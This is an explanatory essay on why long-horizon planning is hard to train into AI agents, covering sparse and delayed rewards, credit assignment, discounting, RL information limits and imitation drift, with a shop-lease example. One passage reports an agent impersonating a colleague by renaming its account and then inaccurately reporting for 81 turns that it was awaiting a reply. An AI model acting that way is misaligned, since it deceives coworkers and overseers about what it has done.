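# Training AI agents to plan over long horizons: scarce feedback and transfer between domains

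## What does it mean for an agent to plan over a long horizon?

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for results that arrive much later, after many further decisions or after months or years. People do it when they take out a mortgage or begin a degree. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly applies to agents, which are systems that act repeatedly in an environment and observe the results. Today an agent is usually a large language model with tools. Developers train agents partly by scoring what they do, but long-horizon plans are hard to score because their results come late and rarely, and by then many other causes have also affected them.

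### The shop and the lease

Suppose an agent manages a small shop for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, writes to suppliers and schedules shifts. In mid-January it has to decide whether to lease a better site, which will be worth the rent only if sales grow. The owner will look at the profit at the end of December.

The shop, its customers, the suppliers and the landlord make up the agent's environment. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action given what it has seen so far. In a language model, the policy is a set of probabilities over what to write next, such as an email or a command to a tool, and training changes those probabilities. A *rollout* (also called an episode or a trajectory) is one complete attempt at a task, here a year of trading from the first order to the final accounts. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, such as the year's profit. The *horizon*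 of an action is the number of dependent decisions between it and the result used to judge it. If the agent makes twenty decisions a day, about 7,000 of them separate the signature in January from the accounts in December. A price change judged by the week's takings has a horizon of about a hundred.

To choose well in January, the agent needs some idea of what each choice leads to. A *world model* is a learned prediction of how the environment changes after an action, such as how many people will walk past the new site, what they will buy, and what happens to the cash if they don't buy anything. With one, the agent can simulate the year with and without the lease before deciding. But each prediction builds on the one before, and *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, describes how the predictions of an ungrounded world model drift away from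 the real environment over a long simulation.

A real shop much like this one, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026 under an agent named Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave the agent $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Within two weeks there was evidence about Luna's smaller decisions. It had hired staff, but it had also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a report by SFGate. Five months of losses reflect badly on the shop's stock and prices, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can turn a profit over the three-year lease.

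### Four things that "long-horizon" can mean

The lease decision in the example is long-horizon in four ways. Thousands of steps follow it, most of a year passes, nobody learns whether it was right until near the end, and it constrains every later choice, because money spent on rent each month cannot be spent on stock. People who write about agents use "long-horizon" for any of these properties, and a task can easily have one without the others.

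A task can have many steps without requiring an agent to plan far ahead. If an agent converts 500 files from an old format to a new one and runs a test after each, a mistake in file 212 shows up before the agent starts on file 213, so each action has a very short horizon. An investment that its owner will judge in ten years involves only one decision, but its feedback delay (the time between an action and the evidence of whether it was right) is a decade. Being good at long sequences of steps would not help with that decision. A task can also last a long time and still give quick feedback. For example, an agent could regulate the heating of a greenhouse for ten years and see the effect of every adjustment within the hour. Even a short task can contain many binding choices. In the puzzle game Sokoban, which takes minutes, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and one careless push into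 a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

These differences matter because each calls for a different remedy in training. A developer can speed up a slow environment by simulating it, if a good simulation exists, but this does not help an agent that makes a mistake once in every fifty steps. Extra tests along the way help with the file conversion, but no valid test in February will show whether the lease was a good idea.

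*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed agent runs, defines a task as long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on retaining state, tracking dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. It separates the horizon a task requires from the horizon of a particular run. Repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so counting steps does not settle which tasks are long. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two of the 98 actions in the log changed anything outside the agent, so the run was long without involving a long plan.

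Step counts are also hard to compare across domains. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) observes that agents controlling a body may break down abruptly on tasks of only a few actions, while agents that browse the web can stay reliable at a similar count. A task's horizon also differs from a model's *context*, the amount of text the model can attend to at once. Chen and colleagues point out that the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and stores its notes, can fit a long task into a short context by summarizing as it goes, though this may lose a detail that a later step needs.

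### Planning, executing and remembering

Planning means choosing a course of action by its expected consequences. The agent running the shop plans in January, when it weighs the lease against the alternatives. It executes that plan when it pays the rent on the first of every month, and it uses memory when it recalls in August that the lease has a break clause with notice due in September. The shop can fail through poor planning, execution or memory, and its year-end accounts would look much the same in each case.

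Formal puzzles come closest to testing planning by itself. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly made tasks. Each model was given the starting state, the goal and the permitted actions, and a program checked every plan. A revised version of the paper added Google's 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Because a model might succeed by recalling familiar puzzles, the researchers also replaced every meaningful name with a random string. Gemini still solved 231. Its written reasoning showed that it recognized four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, but on the other four it solved only seven fewer tasks than before, so recall does not explain the whole result. Unlike the lease, these puzzles have complete rules and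 no unexpected events, and the checker can judge a plan as soon as the model has written it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution by removing the need to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers, then named a word at every turn and asked for the running total, so the model had both the plan and the facts it needed. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best openly available model in the main test had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. The error rate per turn also rose as the run went on, partly because a model that saw its own earlier mistakes in the context became more likely to make new ones. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, and GPT-5, from 2025,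 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These limits will have changed since, but when an agent goes wrong at step 900, its plan may still have been good.

An agent can lose track of its own plans, as two examples from retail show. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, simulates running a vending machine. The worst run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent sensibly ordered goods, but it assumed they had arrived before they had, failed to restock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and finally declared the business closed. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, dismissed an employee who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy Luna had written itself. In both cases, better planning would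 not have helped without a better record of what the agent had already done and decided.

### How a language-model agent learns

Language-model agents learn in three ways, which developers usually combine. The first is predicting text. The model reads an enormous amount of writing and is adjusted to give each next token (a word or piece of a word) a higher probability, given the tokens before it. This feedback is *dense* because every token brings a correction, but the correction depends on what the writer wrote next. The writing includes many business plans, for example, but whether a business survived affects training only if someone wrote that down too. The model can therefore learn the same phrasing from a confident plan that failed as from one that worked.

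The second way is to imitate demonstrations, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect records of an agent doing tasks, keep the good ones and train the model to reproduce the agent's part. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a project that builds simulated office work for agents, trains on filtered records and computes the error only on the tokens in the agent's messages and tool calls, not on what the environment returned. For the shop, the records would be transcripts of years that went well. Imitation has a known weakness over long stretches. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains that, for text in general, the student model trains on situations it would never have reached by itself, and its errors compound once it strays from them. An agent trained only on well-run shops would have no example of what to do if it ran out of money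 in March.

The third way is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts the task itself. A scorer rates each rollout, and training makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable. The scorer may be a learned model or a plain program, such as a set of software tests. No one has to know the right action in advance, which makes the method attractive for tasks like the lease, where experts disagree. But someone has to be able to tell good results from bad, and the agent needs many attempts. Making that many attempts in a real shop would take too long, so researchers use simulated ones. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, lists half a dozen, including Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year.

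### Rewards, credit and discounting

An *outcome reward* scores only the final result of a rollout, such as December's profit. An *intermediate reward* scores a step, a subgoal or a partial result before the end, such as a shelf that is full on Monday morning. An agent trained with only an outcome reward gets *sparse* feedback, because it receives one number for 7,000 decisions.

Suppose the number is good. The cause may be the lease, the price rise in February, or the café that opened across the road and brought people past the door. *Credit assignment* means finding out which actions in a rollout caused its result. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats it as the central challenge of long interactions, because sparse and delayed feedback obscures the link between an action and a distant outcome. For agents, the question also has two levels. *From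 Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) contrasts a model that writes one long answer, where the trainer asks which tokens led to success, with an agent that acts over many turns, where the trainer must first ask which turn was critical. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the trainer runs the same task several times and scores each rollout against the group's average.

The usual way to add up rewards that arrive at different times is the discounted return,

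G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 a reward counts in full however late it comes. At 0.99 per day, a reward that arrives 350 days after the lease counts for 3 per cent of its face value on the day of signing; at 0.999 it counts for 70 per cent. The factor applies per step, and the developer decides what a step is. With 0.99 per decision and twenty decisions a day, the December profit has for practical purposes no weight in January, and the training would favour whatever brings in cash this week. An agent can come out short-sighted because of a setting like this one, quite apart from what it is able to foresee.

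A further method, distillation, gets its feedback from another model. In on-policy distillation, the student produces its own rollouts and a stronger teacher grades every token. In *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026), the grade is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's. Current agents are trained with a mix of all these methods. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model meant to run on a user's own device, starts from a distilled base model and goes through supervised fine-tuning, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning on reward models, automatic checkers and task success. Distillation makes sparse feedback dense, but only as far as the teacher's competence goes, so some model must first have learned to judge leases.

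A lease provides feedback at most once a year. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents and found the same problem throughout. A single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the horizon grows, so researchers create more frequent feedback for the steps in between. Where long-run feedback is scarce, an agent can learn to plan well in one of two ways. Either the ability transfers from tasks with plentiful feedback, which may be shorter or in another domain, or someone has to train the agent with feedback made for the purpose. That feedback has to favour the plans that will actually turn out well.

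## Why is feedback on long-run plans scarce?

The results of a long-run plan take as long to arrive as the plan takes to carry out, so a planner sees few of them. Each result is also hard to learn from because few other cases resemble it, the planner cannot go back and try the alternative, luck and other people affect it, and written records leave out most of the thinking behind the decision. Better data can relieve all of these problems, but it cannot help when nobody could have predicted the result from what was visible at the time. Inadequate data and unpredictable results look alike from outside, because the planner doesn't improve with experience in either case.

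### Results take real time

In reinforcement learning, each round of scored attempts changes the policy the agent uses in the next round. Ignoring the time spent on training itself, a year allows at most 52,560 successive rounds if the task takes ten minutes to attempt and score, but only one if the task is to run a shop for a year.

A rich developer could open 10,000 shops at once and, in December, learn a lot about which January decisions paid off by comparing the 10,000 outcomes. But this is still only one round of feedback, because every shop ran on the policy as it stood in January. Suppose most shops lost money by staying in premises that were too small. Training corrects this, and in the second year the agents lease larger sites. They then have to fill a large shop in August for the first time, and their mistakes don't show up in the accounts until the second December. On a ten-minute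 task, an agent meets the next problem ten minutes after solving the last one.

Staggering the openings doesn't remove the delay. If the developer opens 27 shops a day, results arrive daily from the second year on, but each result is for a policy that is a year out of date, and every correction takes another year to test. Simulators, and early indicators such as the first month's sales, can shorten the wait if they predict the real result well enough.

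### One history, with luck in it

Feedback on long-run plans is scarce partly because planners often can't see how the alternative would have turned out. A chess program can return to move 20 and try a different move, but a shop owner who signs a lease on new premises never finds out how the same year would have gone without it. The owner can look at shops that did not sign, but those probably differed from the start, since owners who expect growth are more likely to sign. A chain with several hundred branches could solve this by choosing at random which ones move. A government that wants to test an industrial strategy can't do the same, because it has only one economy.

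Even a fair comparison needs many cases when luck plays a large part. Suppose a better site raises the chance of a profitable year from 50 to 55 per cent. By the usual statistical standard (a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm and a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference), the chain would need about 1,560 shops with the new lease and as many without. If the better site raised the chance to 70 per cent, about 90 of each would be enough. Most strategic decisions have far fewer comparable cases. The planner can add cases from other cities, trades and decades, but the wider the search, the less those cases resemble the current one.

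Other people also respond to what the planner does. A rival cuts its prices when a new shop opens, and a landlord who sees demand rise asks for more rent. These responses spoil even the experiment with 10,000 shops. If the shops all trade in the same few cities, they take customers from one another, and the developer learns how the policy performs against many copies of itself, which a single shop would never face.

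### Records keep the decision and lose the reasons

People have been signing leases for centuries, but company records contain little of the reasoning behind those decisions. Contracts, accounts, emails and the minutes of meetings show that an owner signed in January and perhaps give a reason. They seldom show which other sites she considered, what made her uneasy about them, or how sure she was. An agent trained to imitate these records learns what owners decided, but very little about how to reach such a decision.

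Asking experts helps less than one would expect, because they can't easily put much of what they know into words. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew, and researchers had to take them through particular incidents to recover the cues. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, and some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so a model trained on all of that literature would have lacked those.

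The researchers could at least find out which babies had been ill, but an interviewer who asks a business owner about a lease has no good way to tell whether the reasons she gives had anything to do with how the year went. Even a founder who wrote down every thought for five years would supply only one rollout, with rewards at rare points such as a funding round or a hire who clearly worked out.

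### Checkable work that an agent cannot practise

Agents improve slowly at some tasks even though the results are quick and easy to check. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives the example of computer use, in which agents operate ordinary websites and applications as a person would (*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, 2026). A program can easily verify whether the agent ordered the right item on Etsy or submitted the tax return, yet Patel says agents have improved at computer use much more slowly than at coding or mathematics. He acknowledges several reasons for this, including that models see far less good multimodal data in their early training and that video uses up the context quickly.

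An underrated reason, according to Patel, is that a domain has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. Developers must be able to run many rollouts in parallel against a copy of the environment that behaves the same way every time and can be replayed. Coding meets this condition because developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software repository with a feature missing and have them all try to add it. They can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's real checkout, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of Gmail or Slack instead, but so far this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once coding agents can build faithful replicas, and projects such as Cowork-Gym, which simulates office work, have already made some progress toward this.

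So engineering can fix the shortage of feedback in computer use. Patel doubts that the same fix will work for building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably or getting a candidate elected. Those rollouts have to happen in the real world. Results may take months or years, and no one can rerun the attempt thousands of times with small changes to learn which action made the difference.

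Patel says the AI laboratories are betting that they will not need to build a training environment for every long-run task, such as winning a Senate race. They expect models trained on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of environments to acquire general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Supporters of the bet accept that models learn very inefficiently from each training example (Patel puts it at a millionth of human efficiency, without a derivation), but they argue that developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Many employees take six months to become useful, and if six months of work fitted into a model's context, the model could learn the job there without any change to its weights. On this view, an agent that had never trained on Senate races would give Lyndon Johnson better advice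 on his 1948 Texas campaign than Johnson could give himself.

Patel calls it an open empirical question whether training on short horizons carries over to long ones, but he leans toward thinking it does not. Part of his evidence is a remark by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, that a model may get worse when its developer trains it at a short context length and then serves it at a long one. Patel adds that he may be reading too much into this remark, and he probably is. Amodei was explaining how models handle more text than they trained on, but a decision with very distant consequences may involve only a page of text.

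Patel would rather have models learn from their work for users. By his estimate, 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users and currently does little to improve the model, although this work is where the model deals with real organizations and makes its real mistakes. Learning from deployment would supply more cases and more varied ones, but the results of long plans would take just as long to arrive and would be as mixed up with luck as they are for human owners. He therefore puts much weight on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each example. People become competent at running businesses after a few attempts or none, so what they know cannot all have come from repetition.

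### Is strategy different from other skilled work?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that AI will have little advantage in long-run strategy. They were disputing the fear that AI systems with long-term goals would overpower humanity, but much of their case concerns feedback. They divide work by how people can judge it. People can evaluate software, architectural drawings and scientific papers on their own merits as soon as they exist. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its design for stability before anyone builds it. A company's ten-year strategy has no such test, and nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

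Barak and Edelman also argue that skill gives less of an advantage as the horizon grows. Over days and weeks, weather forecasts that use heavy computation are much better than simple methods. Further out, the weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that the best model does hardly better than a rule of thumb. They expect economies and politics to behave the same way. They add that reinforcement learning is poorly suited to long plans. If a reward comes only at the end and any step can lead to a dead end, the useful signal may shrink exponentially with the number of steps. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, got around this partly because the rules allow few moves and because a game can go back to an earlier position. They conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and that an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief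 executive.

A reader commenting on their essay objected to its division between short-term and long-term work, because science and engineering need long plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined how one might prove the Poincaré conjecture, but it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A bad choice of software architecture may likewise cause problems much later. Meanwhile, plenty of executives work towards the next quarter and plenty of politicians towards the next election. The objection seems right, and it means that most jobs include both kinds of work. A mathematician, for example, can check a proof on its own merits but not a research programme.

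Other readers pointed out that the delay before feedback on short tasks tends to grow. A developer can judge an agent's code by reading it, or by running it and watching users for an hour, but some faults appear only months later. If the developer then labels that code as bad and trains the agent on the label, the agent learns from a long-delayed result, even though nobody set out to train it on long-term goals.

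The weakest evidence in the essay is a table of cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Male doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while chief executives of companies with 250 or more employees averaged 0.85, though they earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reasoned that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. Critics replied that companies also select executives for experience, persuasiveness and stamina, and people who do well on several criteria are rarely extreme on any one of them. Differences among humans also reveal little about a system far outside the human range. The table even offers some evidence that ability does help, since executives' average scores rose with company size, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at those with 25 to 249 and 0.85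 at the largest. Barak and Edelman allowed that an AI chief executive might have a superhuman intuition that it could not explain, but they saw nothing in the successes of deep learning to support the idea.

The weather comparison is better but also has limits. Weather stays within bounds, so the effect of a disturbance today eventually disappears into the seasonal average. But money and technology can accumulate. Having more cash and better equipment at the end of the first year can help a firm in year ten, even if it has no idea what its market will look like by then, because that early advantage may grow.

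Some of the essay's premises are out of date. In 2022 it could say that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. By 2025 reinforcement learning on automatically checked mathematics and code had become a major stage in training language models, and a year later Patel described it as the laboratories' central bet. Training objectives have also grown longer. GPT-3 learned only to predict the next token, but current agents also learn from the outcome of whole rollouts with many actions. The AI chief executive was a thought experiment in 2022, but it now has a small-scale counterpart in Luna, the AI that manages Andon Market at a loss.

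Barak and Edelman's remark about AlphaZero has held up much better. Reinforcement learning spread to the domains where a developer can restart a thousand agents from the same point, which is the same condition Patel describes. The two essays disagree mainly about learning on the job. Barak and Edelman expected it to matter little. They estimated that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year, so a training set of a trillion tokens holds half a million years' worth (the essay mistakenly gives 5 million). Patel would answer that half a million years of reading may include nothing about a particular shop's customers.

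### When more experience would not help

For decades, psychologists have studied who learns from experience and who only becomes more confident. Klein had studied experts' successes and Kahneman their errors, and they expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues to what will happen, and the planner must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. Nurses and fire commanders meet both conditions. Poker players do too, because skill at finding good bets improves results over many hands, even though any single hand depends heavily on luck.

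A person can meet the conditions for one part of a job but not another. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors, who may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An agent that runs a shop could easily have similarly uneven skills. It places thousands of stock orders and sees within days how the stock from each one sold, but it signs a lease only once in three years, and its skill with orders doesn't show that it has any skill with leases.

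The two conditions separate problems that Patel's list groups together. A day trader gets feedback within hours, thousands of times a year, and can get old prices in any quantity. More data would do little to help, because public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have moved the price. A forester who plants oaks waits decades for a result, but oaks grow in fairly regular ways, so she could learn a great deal from records of old plantations. Larrick and Feiler make the general point in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable.

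When a planner does badly, it is often hard to tell whether the outcomes were unpredictable or the planner had too little practice. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of experts who forecast political and economic events. The experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their example is a good reason to think some of history is unpredictable, but the experts had also had few chances to learn, since a forecaster sees only a handful of long-term forecasts come due in a career. The experts' failure alone is not enough to tell how much was due to unpredictability and how much to lack of practice.

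Experience can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He palpated their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An agent could make the same mistake with its shop. If it expects a product to fail, orders only a few and puts them on the bottom shelf, the product will sell poorly and the prediction will seem correct. Data from ten thousand shops run this way would only make the false lesson look more certain. The agent needs to experiment by giving a proper chance to some products that it expects to fail.

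The lease decision involves both scarce feedback and an unpredictable outcome. Suppose a developer had a million records of such decisions, each with everything the owner could have known in January and the profit in December. An agent trained on them might learn patterns that scarce feedback had hidden, such as that rents above a certain share of sales usually end badly, or that sites near a station do well. It might also learn that good sites make a profit 55 per cent of the time, but find nothing in the January information that predicts which ones will. Perhaps the result depends on later events, such as a café opening across the road in some years and a competitor opening in others. A million more records would make the 55 per cent estimate more precise but would not help the agent predict which good sites will make a profit.

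An agent can still plan well for that remainder by keeping some cash in reserve or paying for a break clause that lets it end its lease in September. But a reward based on the year's profit will often penalize these precautions, because in every year the shop does well, an agent that bought the clause makes slightly less profit than one that didn't.

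## How does a longer horizon raise the cost of learning?

An agent usually needs more feedback to learn a long task than a short one, and that feedback takes longer to arrive. As tasks get longer, complete successes become rarer, each score covers more decisions, the training updates based on that score become noisier, and an agent that learns from demonstrations has more chances to stray from them. All four effects depend on assumptions, and under other assumptions a longer horizon adds almost nothing to the amount of feedback needed.

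### Rare success

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance at each step of making an error that ruins the whole task. To succeed, it has to avoid such an error at all H steps, which it does with probability 0.99^H.

| Steps in the task | Chance of success | Steps of practice per success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 270 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 76,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 23 million |

The last column assumes that the agent finishes each failed run because it gets no signal that the run has failed. Under this assumption, making the task ten times longer multiplies the practice needed for one success by about 85,000.

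Failed attempts also contribute little to learning in many training methods. In GRPO, if every rollout in a group fails, each rollout's reward equals the group's average, so the policy doesn't change. At 1,000 steps, only about one in 1,450 groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them, but neither is quite true. If half of the tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2 per cent risk at every step, the average risk is still 1 per cent, but the agent completes about half of all 1,000-step tasks. But success falls faster than 0.99^H if the risk grows during a run, as it did when Sinha and colleagues tested models without written reasoning.

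Recovering from errors also helps a lot. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten errors makes a fatal error at only 0.1 per cent of steps, so it completes 37 per cent of 1,000-step tasks, the same share as it completed of 100-step tasks without recovery. In the shop, the agent can repair most errors. If it orders too much milk, it can sell the surplus at a discount, but it can't easily undo a bad lease. The formula should therefore count only the decisions that can ruin the business, rather than all 7,000. If there are a dozen of these in the year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the business, the shop survives 89 per cent of the time.

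Under this formula, small improvements per step also have large effects on long tasks. Halving the risk per step, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, raises the success rate at 1,000 steps from 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 150. An agent may therefore seem to master a long task suddenly even though its per-step reliability has been improving slowly.

### Few bits per rollout

A pass-or-fail score contains at most one *bit* of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the agent passes with probability p, the average information in its score is

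h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether a run succeeded gives the trainer an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of success, p, is a half. It gives only about 0.011 bits when one run in a thousand succeeds, because the trainer could nearly always have guessed the result. For the 1,000-step task above, it gives 0.0007 bits. These figures already reflect how rare success is, so adjusting them again for that rarity would count it twice.

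In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning and from pre-training on text. In pre-training, each token is one choice out of about 100,000, so it can supply up to 16 bits, and it still supplies about 3 once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before a pass-or-fail check gets at most one bit from all of them. So does an agent on a task that takes a person an hour or two, though it may write a million tokens. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning offers between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pre-training does, and the ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. He suspects that this makes the resulting skills deep but narrow, with fewer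 of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pre-training runs.

Training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 5.3 million rollouts, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines. At one bit per rollout, that is only about 660 kilobytes of information. The company reasoned that so little information should fit into a small add-on to a model. It added 3 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to a model with 8 billion and trained only the new ones. On mathematics problems, this worked as well as training the whole model.

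Reinforcement learning has worked very well, which is an obvious difficulty for Ord's argument. A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), notes that strong gains often appear within ten training steps. It attributes this to the relevance of the feedback. A pass-or-fail score contains very little information, but all of it concerns the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has no bearing on whether it will complete a particular task, so the useful corrections get lost among the rest. The post points out that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts, with feedback on every token, works less well than reinforcement learning. It gives no figures, but the comparison is useful because imitation should win easily on Ord's measure.

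*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be, using reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, in a model with 7 billion. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76 to 91 per cent, while imitation with the same 13 parameters reached only 83. Training used about 90,000 scored rollouts, which supplied at most 90,000 bits of feedback, and the improvement could be stored in 208 bits. The GSM8K result may overstate the improvement, because the untrained model scores 88 per cent under another set-up in the same paper, and some of the 15 points may come from learning how to present an answer. But across six sets of mathematics problems, most of them harder, training 13 parameters raised the model's average from 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 55 when all the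 parameters were trained.

A few bits of information can also make a large difference to the result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that picking the best of eight finished models uses at most three bits of information about the right answers. The best of the eight may still score far higher than the others.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ord says that his figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth much more than others. The blog post accepts that reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch and needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Developers therefore often train a model first on text that resembles the task, a stage known as mid-training. The amount of feedback needed then depends on how much the model still has to learn. An agent that understands leases but underrates the danger of running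 out of cash may need only a few bits of correction. If it has to learn how passers-by on hundreds of different streets turn into customers, one profit figure per year will never be enough.

Besides the profit figure, a year of trading gives the agent thousands of observations about what people bought and when. Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward uses these observations only as context for the agent's choices. An agent that trained a world model on them would get feedback every day. The one-bit limit therefore applies only to the score, not to everything an agent could learn from a rollout.

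Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses measured results instead of ceilings. From benchmark data for OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimated that a developer must increase computing for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to get the same gain as from a 100-fold increase in the computing used when the model answers. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on this, and adds that the cost of reaching any level of capability falls fast. Neither estimate isolates the effect of a longer horizon.

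### Noisy corrections

To use a score, the trainer has to turn it into a change in the policy. It estimates the *gradient*, which is the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the expected score rises. The basic estimate from one rollout, which Morris and colleagues write out for language models, is

ĝ = R · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H), where g_t = ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here R is the final reward, π is the policy, a_t is the action at step t, and s_t is everything the agent has seen by then. Each g_t is the direction of change in the policy that makes a_t more probable. Because the same R multiplies every term, a profitable year makes all 7,000 of the shop's decisions more probable, including the bad ones.

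This works on average because a bad decision turns up in slightly worse years than its alternatives, so its probability falls over enough rollouts. But the number of rollouts needed tends to grow with the horizon. Suppose that only one of the H steps affects the result, R is +1 or −1, and each g_t is +1 or −1, for pushing a single parameter up or down. The step that affects the result contributes at most 1 on average. Each of the others contributes +1 or −1 at random, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Because the variances of uncorrelated terms add, the noise has a variance of about H and a typical size of √H, which is 10 at 100 steps and about 32 at 1,000.

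Averaging N rollouts divides the variance by N, so the trainer needs about 100 rollouts to bring the noise down to the size of the signal in the short task, and about 1,000 in the long one. Each rollout in the long task is also ten times longer, so the agent takes a hundred times as many steps in total.

The noise doesn't always grow this fast. If the agent is nearly certain of an action, such as copying a supplier's address into an email, then g_t is close to zero and adds very little noise, so the growth depends on the number of steps with a real choice. If every step affects the result in the same way, the useful part of the estimate can also grow about as fast as the noise, and the longer horizon then requires few extra rollouts. A plan that depends on one decision in January is much closer to the case where only the noise grows.

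Luck adds to the noise because it changes R, which multiplies every term. Trainers can remove part of the noise by subtracting an average from the score, as GRPO does with the group's average. If profits are usually within $5,000 of a $50,000 average, subtracting that average makes the noise about ten times smaller. The average direction stays the same because each g_t averages to zero. But the subtraction can't separate the effect of the lease from that of the other 6,999 decisions in the same year, which is what credit-assignment methods are for. A low discount factor would also reduce the noise, but the agent would then learn nothing about the lease.

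### Drift in imitation

Demonstrations avoid all of these problems because the learner starts from successful examples and gets feedback on every action in them. But once the learner strays from the demonstrations, its errors compound, and a longer task gives them more time to grow.

Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per step in a task of H steps, and departs from the expert's behaviour with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it earns nothing from its first departure onward. It then loses H units if it first departs at the first step and one unit if it first departs at the last, so the expected loss is about εH²/2. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the agent loses about half a unit in a 100-step task and about 50 units in a 1,000-step task, a hundred times the loss for ten times the length. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that losses can grow with the square of the horizon even in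 an environment with only three states.

One remedy is to let the agent act and have the expert say what it would have done at each step. This helps if mistakes are recoverable. If a wrong action never adds more than 5 units to the loss, the bound on the loss over H steps grows with 5H instead of H². At 1,000 steps, that is 5,000 instead of a million, before dividing by the number of demonstrations. On-policy distillation works in a similar way, with a stronger model as the expert.

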